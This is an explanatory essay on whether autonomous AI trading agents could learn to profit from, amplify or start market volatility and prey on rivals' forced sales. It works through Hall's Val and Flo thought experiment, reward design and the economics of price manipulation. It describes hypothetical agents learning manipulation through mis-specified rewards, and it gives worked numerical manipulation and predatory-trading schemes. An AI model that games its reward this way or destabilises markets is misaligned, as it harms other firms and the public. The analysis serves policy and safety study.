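# How autonomous trading agents could learn to profit from market volatility and exploit rivals' weaknesses

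## What the concern is and what it depends on

In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the British financial system as a whole, published its view of artificial intelligence in finance. Much of the report, *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), covers hazards that predate AI, such as faulty credit models, cyberattacks and traders crowding into the same positions. But the Committee also raised a less familiar concern, that advanced trading models given more autonomy "might learn that stress events increase their opportunity to make profit" and so act to make such events more likely. A stress event is a period when prices move violently and trading becomes difficult. The Committee added that these models might find weaknesses in other firms' trading strategies and exploit them in ways that trigger or amplify price movements.

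The Committee presented this as a scenario, without giving an example of a model behaving this way or estimating its probability. It said that trading firms had used statistical models for decades and that some had added neural networks, which have many internal weights that are adjusted in training until the outputs fit the data. Firms mostly confined these networks within fixed rules and kept a person involved. They were also experimenting with autonomous trading agents, software that chooses and places trades without a person approving each one, but the Committee did not think these were widely deployed. Officials have continued to raise the concern. In *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), then a deputy governor of the Bank, warned that agents could amplify volatility when markets are under stress. CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* reports that the US Federal Reserve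 governor Michael Barr raised the possibility that self-learning algorithms could manipulate and destabilise markets.

### Val and Flo

Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Committee who began his career as a trader, set out the reasoning at the University of Exeter in May 2024, a year before the Committee's warning. In *Monsters in the deep?*, Hall (2024) described the analysis as an extended thought experiment and his own view, and said the risks came from possible future systems, not from anything he was seeing in the market.

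Hall gave two reasons why market prices stray from fair value, meaning the price that reflects all the available information about what an asset is worth. First, traders miss some information or give it too little weight. Second, they trade under constraints, such as a risk limit, a mandate that permits only certain assets, or a stop-loss, which is an instruction to sell once losses reach a set level. A fund that hits its stop-loss sells even if the asset is cheap. Missed information and constrained trading each offer a way to make money, and Hall imagined one neural network for each.

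"Val" trades on fair value. It learns from past prices and everything it can read about economic fundamentals, then buys assets priced below fair value and sells those priced above it. In ordinary times this usefully pulls prices towards fair value. Hall's concern about Val was breakdown. Researchers showed in 2014 that a change to a photograph of a panda, too slight for a person to notice, could lead a network to classify it with great confidence as a gibbon. Hall asked whether a tiny change in prices might similarly flip a trading signal from buy to strong sell. He also expected investors to put their money into whichever design worked best, leaving many firms with similar positions and ever more borrowing. He had seen something similar early in his career, when the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management nearly collapsed in 1998.

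"Flo" trades on what other traders are about to do, especially the trades they have to make. Hall compared it to a trader who studies psychology and constraints and thinks value traders hopelessly naive. She might follow bond auctions, the rebalancing that funds do at month end, or the way a trend-following fund changes its holdings when prices or volatility change. Simpler versions already exist. High-frequency firms, which trade in fractions of a second, try to predict imminent orders by reading the queue of waiting ones and by submitting small orders to see how the market responds. Some also "back-run" a large institution that keeps buying. They trade against it, then quickly reverse and buy alongside it.

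Val buys an asset that is already cheap. If Flo predicts a lot more selling, it sells the cheap asset and drives the price further below fair value.

Hall argued that a sudden shift in supply and demand hurts Val, but that Flo would learn it can benefit from such shifts. He did not explain why, but the reason follows from how he described the two. On a quiet day, few firms are near their limits, so there is little constrained trading to predict. In a volatile market, many firms hit their limits at once and make large, urgent trades, so a system that forecasts those trades can earn more. Hall then asked why Flo would not act to make such shifts more likely or larger. At the extreme, it might learn that instability offers the best profits, which would give it an incentive to amplify any outside shock. That incentive could have no visible effect on Flo's behaviour until a shock hit. As Hall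 acknowledged, human traders have the same incentive in principle, and regulators address it through market abuse rules. He also argued that agents trained alongside one another might collude, which is a separate problem.

But his question has possible answers. An umbrella seller also gains from rain but has no way to cause it. Whether Flo could cause volatility depends on how markets turn orders into prices and on what Flo can learn in training.

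### From an order to a forced sale

Most large exchanges match share trades through an order book, a list of waiting buy and sell orders. Suppose buyers are waiting to take 1,000 shares at £9.99, 1,000 at £9.98, 1,000 at £9.95 and 1,000 at £9.90. A trader who sells 3,000 at once fills the first three orders, receives about £9.97 a share on average, and leaves £9.90 as the best price anyone will pay. The 9p drop in the best price, caused by the trade itself, is called its price impact. If buyers had been waiting to take 10,000 shares at £9.99, the same sale would not have moved the price. Liquidity is how much one can trade quickly without moving the price far. Many government bonds trade through dealers who quote prices on request, with no central book, but a large enough sale moves those quotes too.

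Volatility is how much prices move over a given time, and analysts usually measure it as the standard deviation of returns. If two shares both start and end the month at £10, but one moves by 5p on a typical day and the other by 50p, the second is roughly ten times as volatile. Volatility and liquidity affect each other. When prices jump about, anyone who leaves an order waiting risks dealing at an out-of-date price, so traders post fewer orders, and each sale then moves the price more.

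Leverage means holding positions with borrowed money. For example, a fund with £10 million of its own might borrow £90 million and hold £100 million of government bonds, from a lender that lets it hold at most ten times its own money. If bond prices fall by 3%, the bonds are worth £97 million and the fund still owes £90 million. Its own money has shrunk to £7 million, which supports only £70 million of bonds, so it must sell £27 million of them at whatever price it can get. This is called a forced trade. If the sale pushes the price down by another 1%, the fund loses a further £0.7 million on the bonds it still holds and must sell £6.3 million more. At ten times leverage, a 1% fall forces the fund to sell about 9% of its holding, and a rival who knows the lender's limit can calculate this in advance.

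Broadly similar selling happened in 2026. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) cites market intelligence that hedge funds cutting their leverage had contributed to a rise in French government bond yields (a bond's yield rises as its price falls). Spillovers into other markets, including British government bonds, were limited.

### How a reward becomes a policy

Val's initial training would be supervised learning, in which a network learns to predict and training shrinks the gap between its predictions and the true values. Hall imagined Flo learning by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. At each step the agent receives a description of the situation, picks an action, and receives a number called the reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that picks an action in each situation, so as to raise the expected value of

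r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward at the first step, r₂ at the next, and γ is a number a little below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. For a trading agent the reward is usually profit adjusted for risk.

A trading agent might decide every minute whether to buy, sell or wait in a single bond. At first its choices are close to random. In some practice runs it happens to sell just as a large seller appears, and it makes money. Training then makes it slightly more likely to sell in similar situations. After enough runs, it reliably sells at the first sign of a large seller. It can learn this without being instructed to, and it need not represent the fact that it is making another firm's losses worse. Its reward is the money it makes, which is the same whether it foresaw the fall in price or helped to cause it.

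Hall's general point was that training targets whatever measure its designers specify, even when that measure is only a stand-in for what they want. His example was the computer game *CoastRunners*, in which a system trained to maximise its score can end up circling endlessly to collect bonus points. In markets the trader's measure is return, and pursuing it is often consistent with the stable and efficient market the public wants.

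Whether an agent learns to push a market into trouble depends partly on the discount factor γ, because doing so costs money first and pays later. With γ at 0.99 per minute, profit that arrives an hour later counts for about 55% of its value, and profit that arrives a full trading day later (510 minutes in London) counts for about 0.6%. An agent trained with this discount has almost no reason to spend money today to cause a crisis tomorrow, even if the eventual gain would be large.

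### Profiting from turbulence, amplifying it and starting it

Discussions of this subject often fail to distinguish between three things an agent might do. The example of the leveraged fund with £100 million of bonds helps show how they differ.

An agent can hold a position that gains when markets are turbulent. For example, it might buy put options, which give it the right to sell bonds at a fixed price and become valuable if bond prices drop sharply. Firms do this every day, often as insurance, and a firm that buys such options and waits can profit from turbulence without causing it.

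An agent can also amplify a price move that is already under way. If bonds have fallen by 3% on bad inflation figures and the fund must sell £27 million, an agent that expects this can sell first, planning to buy back once the fund has finished. The fund then gets a worse price and may have to sell more. This is predatory trading, which means profiting from the price move that another firm's forced trade causes. But the fund also amplifies the fall by selling to meet its lender's demands, even though it loses money by doing so. Automated selling during a crash is therefore weak evidence that the sellers had learned to profit from crashes.

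Starting a price move is the most demanding of these behaviours. On a day with no news, the agent sells enough bonds to push the price down until the fund reaches its limit and has to sell, and then it buys back more cheaply. The agent bears the whole cost of the first push and profits only if the fund, or someone like it, reacts. A trader who did this deliberately might be committing market manipulation, which is trading or spreading information to create a false or artificial price, though the legal tests differ by country.

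Hall mostly argues that Flo could amplify outside shocks. The Committee's sentence of April 2025 also covers making a shock more likely to happen. Evidence for one claim is not necessarily evidence for the other, although an agent that already holds the put options has more to gain both from selling into a fall and from setting one off.

### Four conditions

For the full concern, in which an agent learns to bring about stress because stress is profitable, four things have to be true of the same agent in the same market:

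1. Volatility pays the agent's firm.
2. The agent can learn that its own trades raise volatility.
3. It can find a rival's weak point.
4. The trade still profits after costs, limits and other traders' responses.

If one of these conditions fails, a milder form of the problem may remain. An agent that never learns anything about its own influence on the market can still join a sell-off because doing so has been profitable before, and so make the sell-off larger.

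Whether a firm profits from volatility depends on what it does. A firm that owns options can gain from it, while a leveraged fund can be ruined by it. A firm that stands ready to buy and sell all day can set a wider gap between its buying and selling prices when markets are volatile, but it may be left holding assets whose price is falling. Economists can work out without AI which positions gain and under what assumptions, then check the answer against trading firms' profits in past turbulent periods.

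Whether an agent can learn that its own trades raise volatility depends on where it trains. It cannot learn this from a replay of past prices, because recorded prices don't respond to its orders. It needs either live trading or a reactive simulation, an artificial market whose prices do respond. Slow effects are hard to learn from live trading. Suppose an order shifts the price by 0.01% in a market that typically moves 1% a day. If the agent measures the price at the end of the day, it would need about 40,000 trials for the average effect to be two standard errors from zero. If it measures after five seconds, when such a market has moved about 0.013% (assuming moves grow with the square root of time), it would need seven. So an agent might plausibly discover in live trading how its orders affect prices over the next few seconds, but it seems much less likely to discover that they can set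 off a week of forced selling in a bond market.

The Committee made a related point when it explained why autonomous strategies were hard to build: high-quality data are scarce in many markets, and neural networks can perform unexpectedly when volatility conditions differ from those in their training. Crises are rare, so an agent that learns only from history has few examples to teach it that they can be profitable. It is more likely to learn this in simulation, so experiments with learning agents in reactive simulations are the most direct evidence on this condition. They show what an agent can learn in a simulated market, but how far that carries over to real markets depends on how closely the other simulated traders resemble real ones. Agents built on language models need separate experiments, since they might skip the trial and error by drawing on accounts in their training text of how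 people have moved markets.

A rival's weak point is usually a constraint, such as the fund's borrowing limit, and firms have good reason to keep theirs private. Theoretical models of predatory trading show what a trader can do with knowledge of a rival's constraint, and market records show whether people have obtained that knowledge. Experiments are needed to establish whether software can infer it from prices and orders. Hall's examples suggest that some of it can be inferred, because small orders provoke revealing responses and outsiders can study how a trend-following fund reacts to prices. However, the Bank of England noted that AI could improve firms' risk management, so that price moves catch fewer leveraged firms unprepared. There would then be fewer weak points to find.

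Of these conditions, net profit is the one that simulations overstate most. An agent that sells to push a price down must later buy back, which pushes the price up again, so it tends to lose money on the round trip unless someone else reacts. Its own firm may also stop it partway. Hall wanted such agents to run under tightly monitored risk and stop-loss limits, with human oversight and a kill switch. Surveys of systems in use can establish whether firms impose such limits, and records of real manipulation show whether the trade was still profitable against counterparties who had money at stake. Some of those counterparties trade on fair value. When Flo pushes a bond below what it is worth, Val buys it, so a simulated market with too few traders like Val will make Flo's trade look easier than it is.

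## When volatility pays, and when causing it pays

Volatility moves money between firms, and dealers collect a good deal of it by widening the gap between their buying and selling prices. A dealer that normally quotes £99.99 to buy a share and £100.01 to sell one earns 2p on each share it buys and resells. On a volatile day it might quote £99.95 and £100.05, earning 10p, and it will probably have more customers because investors are rearranging their portfolios. Citadel Securities, one of the largest American dealers, made a record $4.3 billion of trading revenue in the turbulent first quarter of 2026, according to DAS INVESTMENT's *Citadel Securities verdient 4,3 Milliarden Dollar in drei Monaten*.

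The wider gap partly compensates the dealer for risk. Suppose a customer sees some news before the dealer does and buys a share at £100.05, and the price then jumps to £101. The dealer has lost 95p on that share, which wipes out the 5p it makes on each of 19 others. It also loses money on any shares it is holding when the price falls. Virtu, another large dealer, warns investors that its results depend on trading volume and volatility, and that its market making could produce material losses.

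Funds with spare cash can gain by buying from firms that have to sell. A buyer who buys the leveraged fund's £27 million of bonds for 1% less than they are worth makes roughly £270,000 if the price recovers. But the price may fall further first, and a buyer who borrowed the money could be forced to sell too.

Short sellers borrow shares, sell them, and hope to buy them back at a lower price. They profit from a fall rather than from volatility itself, and a sharp rise can ruin them. In share markets, though, falls and volatility tend to occur together. Ellersgaard, Jönsson and Poulsen note in *The Fundamental Theorem of Derivative Trading* that returns on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, clearly moved in the opposite direction to volatility in the turmoil after Lehman Brothers defaulted in September 2008.

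### What a hedged option earns

An option holder can profit from volatility without betting on its direction. A call option, for example, gives the right to buy a share at a fixed price. Its delta is the change in its value when the share price rises by £1. A trader whose calls have a total delta of 100,000 can sell 100,000 shares short, so that gains and losses from small price moves cancel out. Delta increases as the share price rises, at a rate called gamma (unrelated to the discount factor γ). The trader therefore profits from a large move either way, because the calls gain more than the short shares lose when the price rises, and lose less than the short shares gain when it falls. But the calls also lose a little value every day, since less time remains for a big move to happen.

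For a trader who adjusts the hedge once a day, the day's profit is approximately

½G(r² − σ²)

where G is gamma times the squared share price, r is the day's return, and σ is the daily volatility already built into the option's price, which traders call implied volatility. With G = £500 million and σ = 1%, the results are:

| Move in the share price | r² − σ² | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.0001 | −£25,000 |
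| 1% up or down | 0 | £0 |
| 2% up or down | 0.0003 | £75,000 |
| 4% up or down | 0.0015 | £375,000 |

The formula squares each day's return, so one large move pays far more than several smaller ones that add up to the same amount. Four days of 1% moves earn nothing, while one 4% move and three flat days earn £300,000.

The formula ignores changes in G, which varies with the share price and as the option nears its end. It also ignores any change in the market's view of future volatility, which would alter the option's current price. Daviaud shows that for S&P 500 options the gap between implied and actual volatility is often not the main source of a hedged trader's profit. A variance swap is a more direct bet on volatility. It pays according to the squared daily moves in a price, less an amount fixed at the start. It gives what *More Than You Ever Wanted to Know About Volatility Swaps* calls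 "pure exposure to volatility", and its owner has no delta to hedge.

The formula for an option seller's profit is the buyer's with the sign reversed. Sellers seem to do better on average, since Ellersgaard and colleagues observe that implied volatility is typically higher than the volatility that follows. They simulated 36 successive three-month trades in S&P 500 options between July 2004 and July 2013, selling options when their volatility forecast was below the implied figure and buying them otherwise. The trades made money on average, but the standard deviation of the results was about twice the average profit.

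An agent trained on that kind of history might well learn to sell options. It would then lose money in turbulence and have a reason to keep the market calm, which is the opposite of the Bank of England's worry. But its hedging could still make a crash worse. To stay hedged with G = £500 million, an option seller must trade about G × r of shares in the same direction as the market, so after a 4% fall it must sell £20 million. The option holder must buy £20 million to stay hedged, which softens the fall it is profiting from. If it wanted a bigger fall, it would have to trade against its own hedge.

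### Why pushing the price usually earns nothing

All these gains go to a firm that already holds the right position when volatility arrives. A firm that tries to cause the volatility has to trade and later reverse the trade. Suppose every 10,000 shares sold lowers a £100 price by £0.10, and every 10,000 bought raises it by the same amount. An agent that sells 100,000 shares pushes the price from £100 to £99 and receives £99.50 a share on average. Buying them back pushes the price from £99 to £100, so it also pays £99.50 on average. The agent has moved the market by about 1% twice but earned nothing, and after commissions it has lost money. If other investors bring the price back to £100 before the agent buys, it pays £100.50 on average and loses £100,000 before commissions.

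Huberman and Stanzl (2004), in *Price Manipulation and Quasi-Arbitrage*, looked for the conditions under which no such round trip can make money. Their trader has no special knowledge of the asset's value, but can trade any amount, using orders that execute at once at the going price. News arrives at random, and other people's orders are also random and average out to zero. Each of the trader's orders can have a permanent effect, which shifts all later prices, and a temporary one, which changes only the price of that order. Huberman and Stanzl define price manipulation as a series of trades that ends with no position and has a positive expected profit, which is narrower than the legal definition.

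They proved that if the market reacts to orders in the same way at all times, only a linear permanent effect rules out manipulation. Doubling an order must double the shift in price, and a sale must lower the price by as much as an equal purchase raises it. The temporary effect need not be linear. It is enough that it is symmetric for buying and selling, and that each order's average price is worse than the starting price by at least half the permanent shift it causes. The agent above moves the price by £1 and trades on average £0.50 away from the starting price, which is exactly half the shift, so it breaks even.

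Huberman and Stanzl construct a trade to exploit every departure from linearity. If buying 10,000 shares raises the price by £0.10 but selling 10,000 lowers it by only £0.08, the trader buys first and then sells. Buying 100,000 shares raises the price from £100 to £101, at an average of £100.50. Selling them lowers it to £100.20, at an average of £100.60, for a profit of £10,000. With 200,000 shares, the profit is £40,000. The profit grows with the square of the quantity, while a per-share commission grows only in proportion to the quantity, so a large enough trade overcomes any such commission.

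In the same paper, Huberman and Stanzl also showed that bluffing fails in Albert Kyle's 1985 model, which economists still use widely. Dealers in the model cannot tell informed orders from random ones, so they adjust the price after both. The economist Fischer Black had conjectured that a trader with no information could exploit this by pretending to have some. But liquidity in the model is nearly constant over time, so whatever the trader gains by pushing the price up, he loses when his selling pushes it back down.

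### The square-root problem

Measurements of real markets are hard to reconcile with this theory. An order moves the price roughly in proportion to the square root of its size, so a large order has less effect per share than a small one. Suppose an order for 1,000 shares moves the price by 3p and an order for 10,000 moves it by 10p, with both effects permanent. A trader could buy 100,000 shares in a hundred small orders, raising the price by £3, then sell them in ten large ones, lowering it by only £1. The profit would be about £100,000, and anyone could repeat the trade.

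Most price impact fades. In *No-dynamic-arbitrage and market impact*, Gatheral (2010) modelled impact that depends on how fast the trader is buying or selling, and then decays. He assumed that round trips cannot make money on average and worked out which kinds of decay are consistent with which shapes of impact. If impact decays exponentially, losing the same fraction every minute, it must be linear in trading speed. If it grows as trading speed to the power *a* and fades as time to the power −*b*, then *a* + *b* must be at least 1. A square-root law (*a* = 0.5) with *b* = 0.5 just meets this condition.

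*Optimal execution with nonlinear transient market impact* (2014) warned that a model could meet Gatheral's conditions and still allow manipulation. Lee (2026) confirmed this in *Price manipulation in nonlinear transient impact models*, proving that with power-law decay, any value of *a* other than 1 leaves a profitable round trip, whatever the value of *b* between 0 and 1. Suppose a trader pumps up the price by buying 1,000 shares a minute for nine minutes and selling 9,000 in the tenth. Under a square-root law, the buying raises the price by 9 units and the selling lowers it by only 3, so the trader ends with no extra shares and a higher price. If the bursts are quick enough, the pumping costs almost nothing, because the trader buys and sells at nearly the same price. The trader can then sell a small holding bought beforehand at a profit.

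This does not mean that real markets offer free profit. Lee points out that the result is no reason to reject the measured square-root pattern. The free profit arises because the model applies the square root to each moment's trading and then lets the result decay. It disappears if the model first lets the trading pressure decay and then takes the square root of what remains. Mastromatteo, Bouchaud and colleagues (2014) had already built a model of the order book that reproduces the square-root law and proved it free of manipulation, and *A Generalized Langevin Model of Latent Liquidity and Concave Price Impact* (2026) reaches a similar result by a different method. Trading costs can also remove the profit. In Lee's model, a bid-ask spread (the gap between dealers' buying and selling prices) is not enough by itself if nothing limits the speed of trading, and neither is a cost that rises with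 the square of the speed. Together they remove the profit for every impact law that flattens out as orders grow.

This matters to anyone who trains agents in a simulated market, because the faulty version is a standard model and easy to code. An agent trained in it could learn to make money by churning the price, but only because of the simulator's equations. An experimenter can guard against this by searching for profitable round trips before adding other traders.

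### Openings in real markets

The most natural way around the obstacle is to use changes in liquidity, pushing the price when the market is thin and unwinding when it is deep. In an example from Huberman and Stanzl, the price starts at $10. Each unit bought in the first two periods raises the price by $1, and trades in the third period don't move it. A trader who buys *q* units in each of the first two periods and sells all of them in the third makes *q*² dollars. With *q* = 10, the trader pays $20 a unit in the first period and $30 in the second, sells all 20 units at $30, and makes $100.

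Selling in a deep market and buying back in a thinner one loses money, which is a problem for an agent that tries to cause a crisis. If its selling frightens other traders into withdrawing their orders, buying back the shares becomes more expensive, unless forced sellers supply them.

Linked assets offer another way to profit from moving prices. In Huberman and Stanzl's example, buying one unit of asset A raises its own price by $1 and asset B's by 50 cents, while buying B raises only B's price. A trader buys three units of B and then eight of A, which lifts B by another $4. Selling the B makes $9, and selling the A loses $8. To rule this out, trades in A must affect B's price exactly as much as trades in B affect A's. *Cross-impact and no-dynamic-arbitrage* (Schneider and Lillo, 2016) extends Gatheral's framework to several assets and derives limits on these cross-effects that researchers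 can check against market data. The trader in the example earns only $1 from 22 trades, so ordinary trading costs could easily erase the profit, but an agent that trades hundreds of related bonds would have many pairs to search.

### A second position tied to the price

A trader can profit more dependably from moving a price if it also holds something whose value depends on that price. The classic example is a cash-settled futures contract. Two parties agree a price today, and when the contract ends, one pays the other the difference between that price and the market price, without delivering any shares. In the two-period model in Kumar and Seppi's *Futures Manipulation with "Cash Settlement"* (1992), traders with no inside information profit on average by taking a futures position and then trading the underlying asset to move the settlement price.

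With the earlier numbers, suppose an agent has sold futures on 500,000 shares at £100. Just before settlement, it sells 100,000 shares and drives the price down to £99, which earns it £500,000 on the futures. Even if the share price recovers fully before the agent buys the shares back, the round trip costs £100,000, leaving a profit of £400,000. The futures gain rises in proportion to the price move, while the round-trip cost rises with the square of the move, so smaller moves earn more per pound of cost. With a bid-ask spread, the trade is still profitable if the futures position is above a minimum size.

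Kumar and Seppi found that profits from this kind of manipulation fall to zero as more manipulators join in. An exchange can also make it harder by basing settlement on an average over a longer period, so that a manipulator has to hold the price down for longer. Requiring delivery of the actual asset is a less certain remedy. *Manipulation of Cash-Settled Futures Contracts* (Pirrong, 2001) showed that a well-designed delivery contract is harder for a large buyer to corner than any given cash-settled one, but easier for large sellers to manipulate. *Competition and Manipulation in Derivative Contract Markets* (Zhang, 2019) describes equilibria in which manipulation leaves every trader worse off, including the manipulators. *High Frequency Manipulation at Futures Expiry* (Agarwalla, Jacob and Varma, 2014) discusses a case from September 2012 in which India's securities regulator alleged manipulation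 of settlement prices in single-stock futures.

Futures reward a move in one direction. The second position, which is more relevant to the Bank's concern, pays for volatility itself. Take a variance swap that pays £250 million × r² for each day's return, measured from one closing price to the next, where the £250 million corresponds to the hedged option's ½G. On a day with no news, the agent sells 100,000 shares just before the close, pushes the price down by 1%, and lets it recover the next day. The swap pays £25,000 for each of the two moves, but the round trip costs £100,000. The push would be profitable only if the swap were more than twice as large. Changing the size of the push would not help, because the gain and the cost both grow with its square.

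Suppose the share has already fallen by 3% on bad news. If the agent pushes the fall to 4%, the day's payment rises from £225,000 to £400,000. The recovery adds £25,000 on average, so the agent gains about £200,000 from a push that still costs roughly £100,000. If the market has also become half as liquid, 50,000 shares produce the same push and the cost halves, assuming the market is no thinner when the agent buys back. A position that pays for squared moves therefore gives its owner a much stronger reason to amplify a shock than to start one.

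### Other traders who react

The theorems treat everyone else's orders as random, so they don't cover markets in which the agent's trades provoke other trades. In the earlier example, the agent sells 100,000 shares and pushes the price down to £99. If the drop prompts others to sell 50,000 more, the price falls to £98.50, and the agent can buy back at an average of £99, making £50,000 without a second position. If the drop instead attracts bargain hunters who buy 50,000, the price recovers to £99.50, and the agent buys back at an average of £100 and loses £50,000. Whether the agent profits depends on which group responds more strongly, the sellers or the bargain hunters.

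Traders may sell after a price fall because they read it as a sign of bad news, because they follow trends, or because a lender requires it. If the agent keeps selling without any bad news behind it, the first group should eventually stop treating its sales as a signal. A fund at its borrowing limit has to sell even if it has learned the same thing, so rivals' forced sales remain exploitable for longer.

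### What a learning agent would be paid for

A reinforcement learning agent may be rewarded for profit it couldn't actually collect. Suppose an agent buys 100,000 shares at an average of £100.50 and the last trade is at £101. If the training run ends there and the software values the holding at the last price, the agent earns a reward of £50,000 for a profit that would vanish if it had to sell. Over many runs, it would learn to push up the price of whatever it already held. The designer can prevent this by making the agent close its position before the reward is calculated.

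If profit is measured correctly, rewarding an agent for it does not by itself encourage the agent to cause volatility. When price impact is linear and constant over time, and other traders' orders are random, pushing the price earns nothing and costs commission, so the agent learns to do it less. Causing volatility raises the expected reward only if impact differs between buying and selling or changes over time, if the agent holds a second position tied to the price, or if other traders react by trading in the same direction.

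The second position must also count towards the agent's reward. An agent rewarded only for its profit on shares has no incentive to move a closing price to benefit another desk's variance swap. But a firm that wants software to manage options and their hedges together would naturally reward it for the combined profit. If those options gain from volatility, the agent then stands to gain from a larger price move.

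## How one firm profits from another's forced trades

An agent that owns no options can still profit from pushing a price if the push makes another firm trade. Suppose again that every 10,000 shares bought or sold move a £100 price by £0.10. A rival fund has bought these shares with borrowed money and must sell 200,000 of them if the price falls to £99. The agent sells 100,000 shares, taking the price from £100 to £99 at an average of £99.50. The rival's forced sale takes the price down to £97. The agent then buys back its 100,000 shares at an average of £97.50 and makes £200,000.

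If the agent has misjudged the rival's limit, no forced sale follows. A value buyer who thinks the share is worth £100 buys 100,000 shares and brings the price back up, so the agent must buy back at an average of £100.50 and loses £100,000. To profit on average, before costs, the agent therefore needs to be right more than one time in three.

How sure it needs to be depends on how close the price already is to the limit. If the agent must sell *q* shares to reach the limit and the rival must then sell *F*, the gain from being right is proportional to *q* × *F* and the loss from being wrong to *q* × *q*. The agent breaks even when its chance of being right is

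q / (q + F)

For a forced sale of 200,000 shares, this gives:

| Distance to the limit | Shares the agent must sell | Gain if right | Loss if wrong | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £0.20 | 20,000 | £40,000 | £4,000 | 9% |
| £1 | 100,000 | £200,000 | £100,000 | 33% |
| £2 | 200,000 | £400,000 | £400,000 | 50% |
| £4 | 400,000 | £800,000 | £1,600,000 | 67% |

As with the variance swap, amplifying a shock is a much better trade than starting one. When bad news has already brought the price within 20p of the limit, the agent can break even while being wrong ten times for every time it is right. On a quiet day with the limit £4 away, it must be right two times in three to break even, and it risks £1.6 million.

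The table assumes that no bargain hunters buy between the forced sale and the agent's purchase. If they buy 100,000 shares then in the original example, the agent's gain halves to £100,000 and it has to be right half the time to break even. If they buy 200,000, the agent gains nothing even when it is right.

### One predator

The standard theory of these trades comes from Brunnermeier and Pedersen (2005), in *Predatory Trading*. Their market has a few large traders, such as hedge funds, and many long-term investors, such as pension funds. The asset will pay μ on average at a later date, but long-term investors want a discount for holding a lot of it. Until then its price is

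p = μ − λ(S − X)

where S is the number of shares in existence, X is the number the large traders hold, and λ is how much the price falls for each extra share that long-term investors have to hold. The large traders would all like more shares, since the price is below μ, but each has a limit on its holding. There is also a limit on how fast they can trade without paying extra. Then one of them gets into difficulty and must sell everything, and the others find out immediately.

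In the paper's numerical example there are 40 shares, μ is 140 and λ is 1. Two large traders hold 8 shares each, and the price starts at 116. Each trader can hold at most 10 shares. One of them has to sell all 8 of its shares. If the other trader, the survivor, waited, the price would fall to 108, then rise to 110 as the survivor bought two more shares and reached its limit. Instead, the survivor sells its 8 shares at the same time. The price falls to 100, and the survivor then buys 10 shares, which brings the price back to 110. Brunnermeier and Pedersen call the extra fall below 110 overshooting.

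The distressed trader gets an average of 108 a share, when it would have got 112 by selling alone. It loses 32 in total, and the survivor is better off by the same amount. The survivor knows the price will end up at 110, but it keeps selling below that price. It sells its last share for about 101 and can buy it back for 100.50, because the distressed trader is still pushing the price down.

The survivor's profit comes entirely from the other trader's selling. Its own effect on the price earns it nothing, for the same reason that a simple round trip earns nothing. In the opening example, the agent's £2 a share is exactly how far the rival's sale moved the price. Brunnermeier and Pedersen use this source of profit to distinguish predatory trading from price manipulation. The distinction is clear when the rival was going to sell anyway, but less so when the agent itself pushed the price to the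 rival's limit.

The survivor does so well partly because nobody else tries to buy at 100 and sell at 110. Long-term investors in the model buy more as the price falls, but they lack the information, skill or time to predict a rebound.

### More predators, or more buyers

When several predators compete, each wants to buy back before the rest do, so they all start buying while the distressed traders are still selling. Brunnermeier and Pedersen illustrate this by dividing the same total holdings among more and more traders, a third of whom are in distress. The price overshoots by 3.3 points with two predators and one distressed trader, by 0.8 with six predators, and by less than 0.3 with eighteen. Even with unlimited predators, the distressed traders get less than they would from a secret sale, because the price drops before they have sold most of their shares.

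The surviving traders don't prey on a distressed one if there are at least two of them and they have enough room to buy. They buy immediately instead, and the price rises throughout the sale. With three traders, one of them in distress, this happens if each held less than half its limit beforehand. With eleven, less than 90% is enough. But Brunnermeier and Pedersen argue that traders won't always keep that much in reserve, because spare capacity costs money in normal times and is profitable only in an occasional crisis.

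A seller who expects plenty of buyers may do better to announce the sale. Admati and Pfleiderer (1991), in *Sunshine Trading and Financial Market Equilibrium*, found that investors who announce the size of their orders in advance typically lower their own trading costs. The announcement signals that the order doesn't reflect private bad news, so buyers have less reason to demand a discount. It also gives buyers time to arrive. Other traders' costs could rise or fall.

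The strongest objection to the idea that predictable trades attract predators is that traders who know about a large sale may buy from the seller instead of selling alongside. Schoeneborn and Schied (2007), in *Liquidation in the Face of Adversity*, found that either can happen, depending on the market's liquidity, how many of these traders there are and how long they have to trade.

Bessembinder, Carrion and colleagues (2015), in *Liquidity, Resiliency and Market Quality Around Predictable Trades*, showed that whether traders who anticipate a sale help or hurt the seller depends largely on how quickly prices recover after a trade. Suppose everyone knows that a fund will sell 200,000 shares at noon, and price impact is £0.10 per 10,000 shares but fades completely within an hour. On its own, the fund would push the price from £100 to £98 and get £99 a share on average. A trader who knows about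 the sale sells 50,000 shares at ten o'clock, at an average of £99.75, and the price recovers to £100. At noon the trader buys 50,000 shares while the fund is selling, so the price falls only to £98.50 and both trade at an average of £99.25. The trader makes £25,000, and the fund gets £50,000 more than it would have alone.

If the impact were permanent, the early sale would leave the price at £99.50 when the fund started selling, and the fund would get only £98.75 a share. The trader would make £50,000. These trades hurt the fund unless the market recovers quickly, in which case they help it. Bessembinder and colleagues found that competition between several such traders helps the seller unless the impact is entirely permanent.

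The objection works well for a pension fund's planned sale in a calm market. It is weaker for the forced sales that worry the Bank of England, because those happen when many potential buyers have also lost money and prices may take days to recover. An agent trained mostly in calm markets could well learn to buy from forced sellers, which helps them. If it adapts to conditions, it might sell alongside them in a crisis.

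Exchanges can weaken the incentive to prey by stopping continuous trading and holding an auction in which all orders execute at one price. In Brunnermeier and Pedersen's model, predators don't sell in such an auction because they can no longer sell early in the price fall and buy at the bottom. A lone predator doesn't buy in the auction either, but the price still overshoots less than it would without the auction.

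### Loss spirals

Brunnermeier and Pedersen also consider traders who must sell if their wealth falls below a certain level, so other traders' selling can force them to sell too. They find that a trader needs more wealth to survive when it expects more of the others to fail. In one example, a loss forces trader D to sell. If everyone expects only D to fail, predators sell briefly and the others survive. If everyone expects A, B and C to fail too, predators sell for longer, the price falls further, and A, B and C do fail. In both cases, the expectation proves correct. Two predators may also be able to bring down a trader together when neither could alone.

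Prices can spiral down even without predatory traders. *Market Liquidity and Funding Liquidity*, by Brunnermeier and Pedersen, models traders who normally steady the market by using borrowed money to buy from people in a hurry to sell. When these traders lose money, they fall into the same loop as the bond fund described earlier, in which each forced sale lowers the price and leads to another.

If a 1% fall forces sales that lower the price by another 0.5%, and each later round is again half as large, the total fall is roughly

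1% + 0.5% + 0.25% + … = 2%

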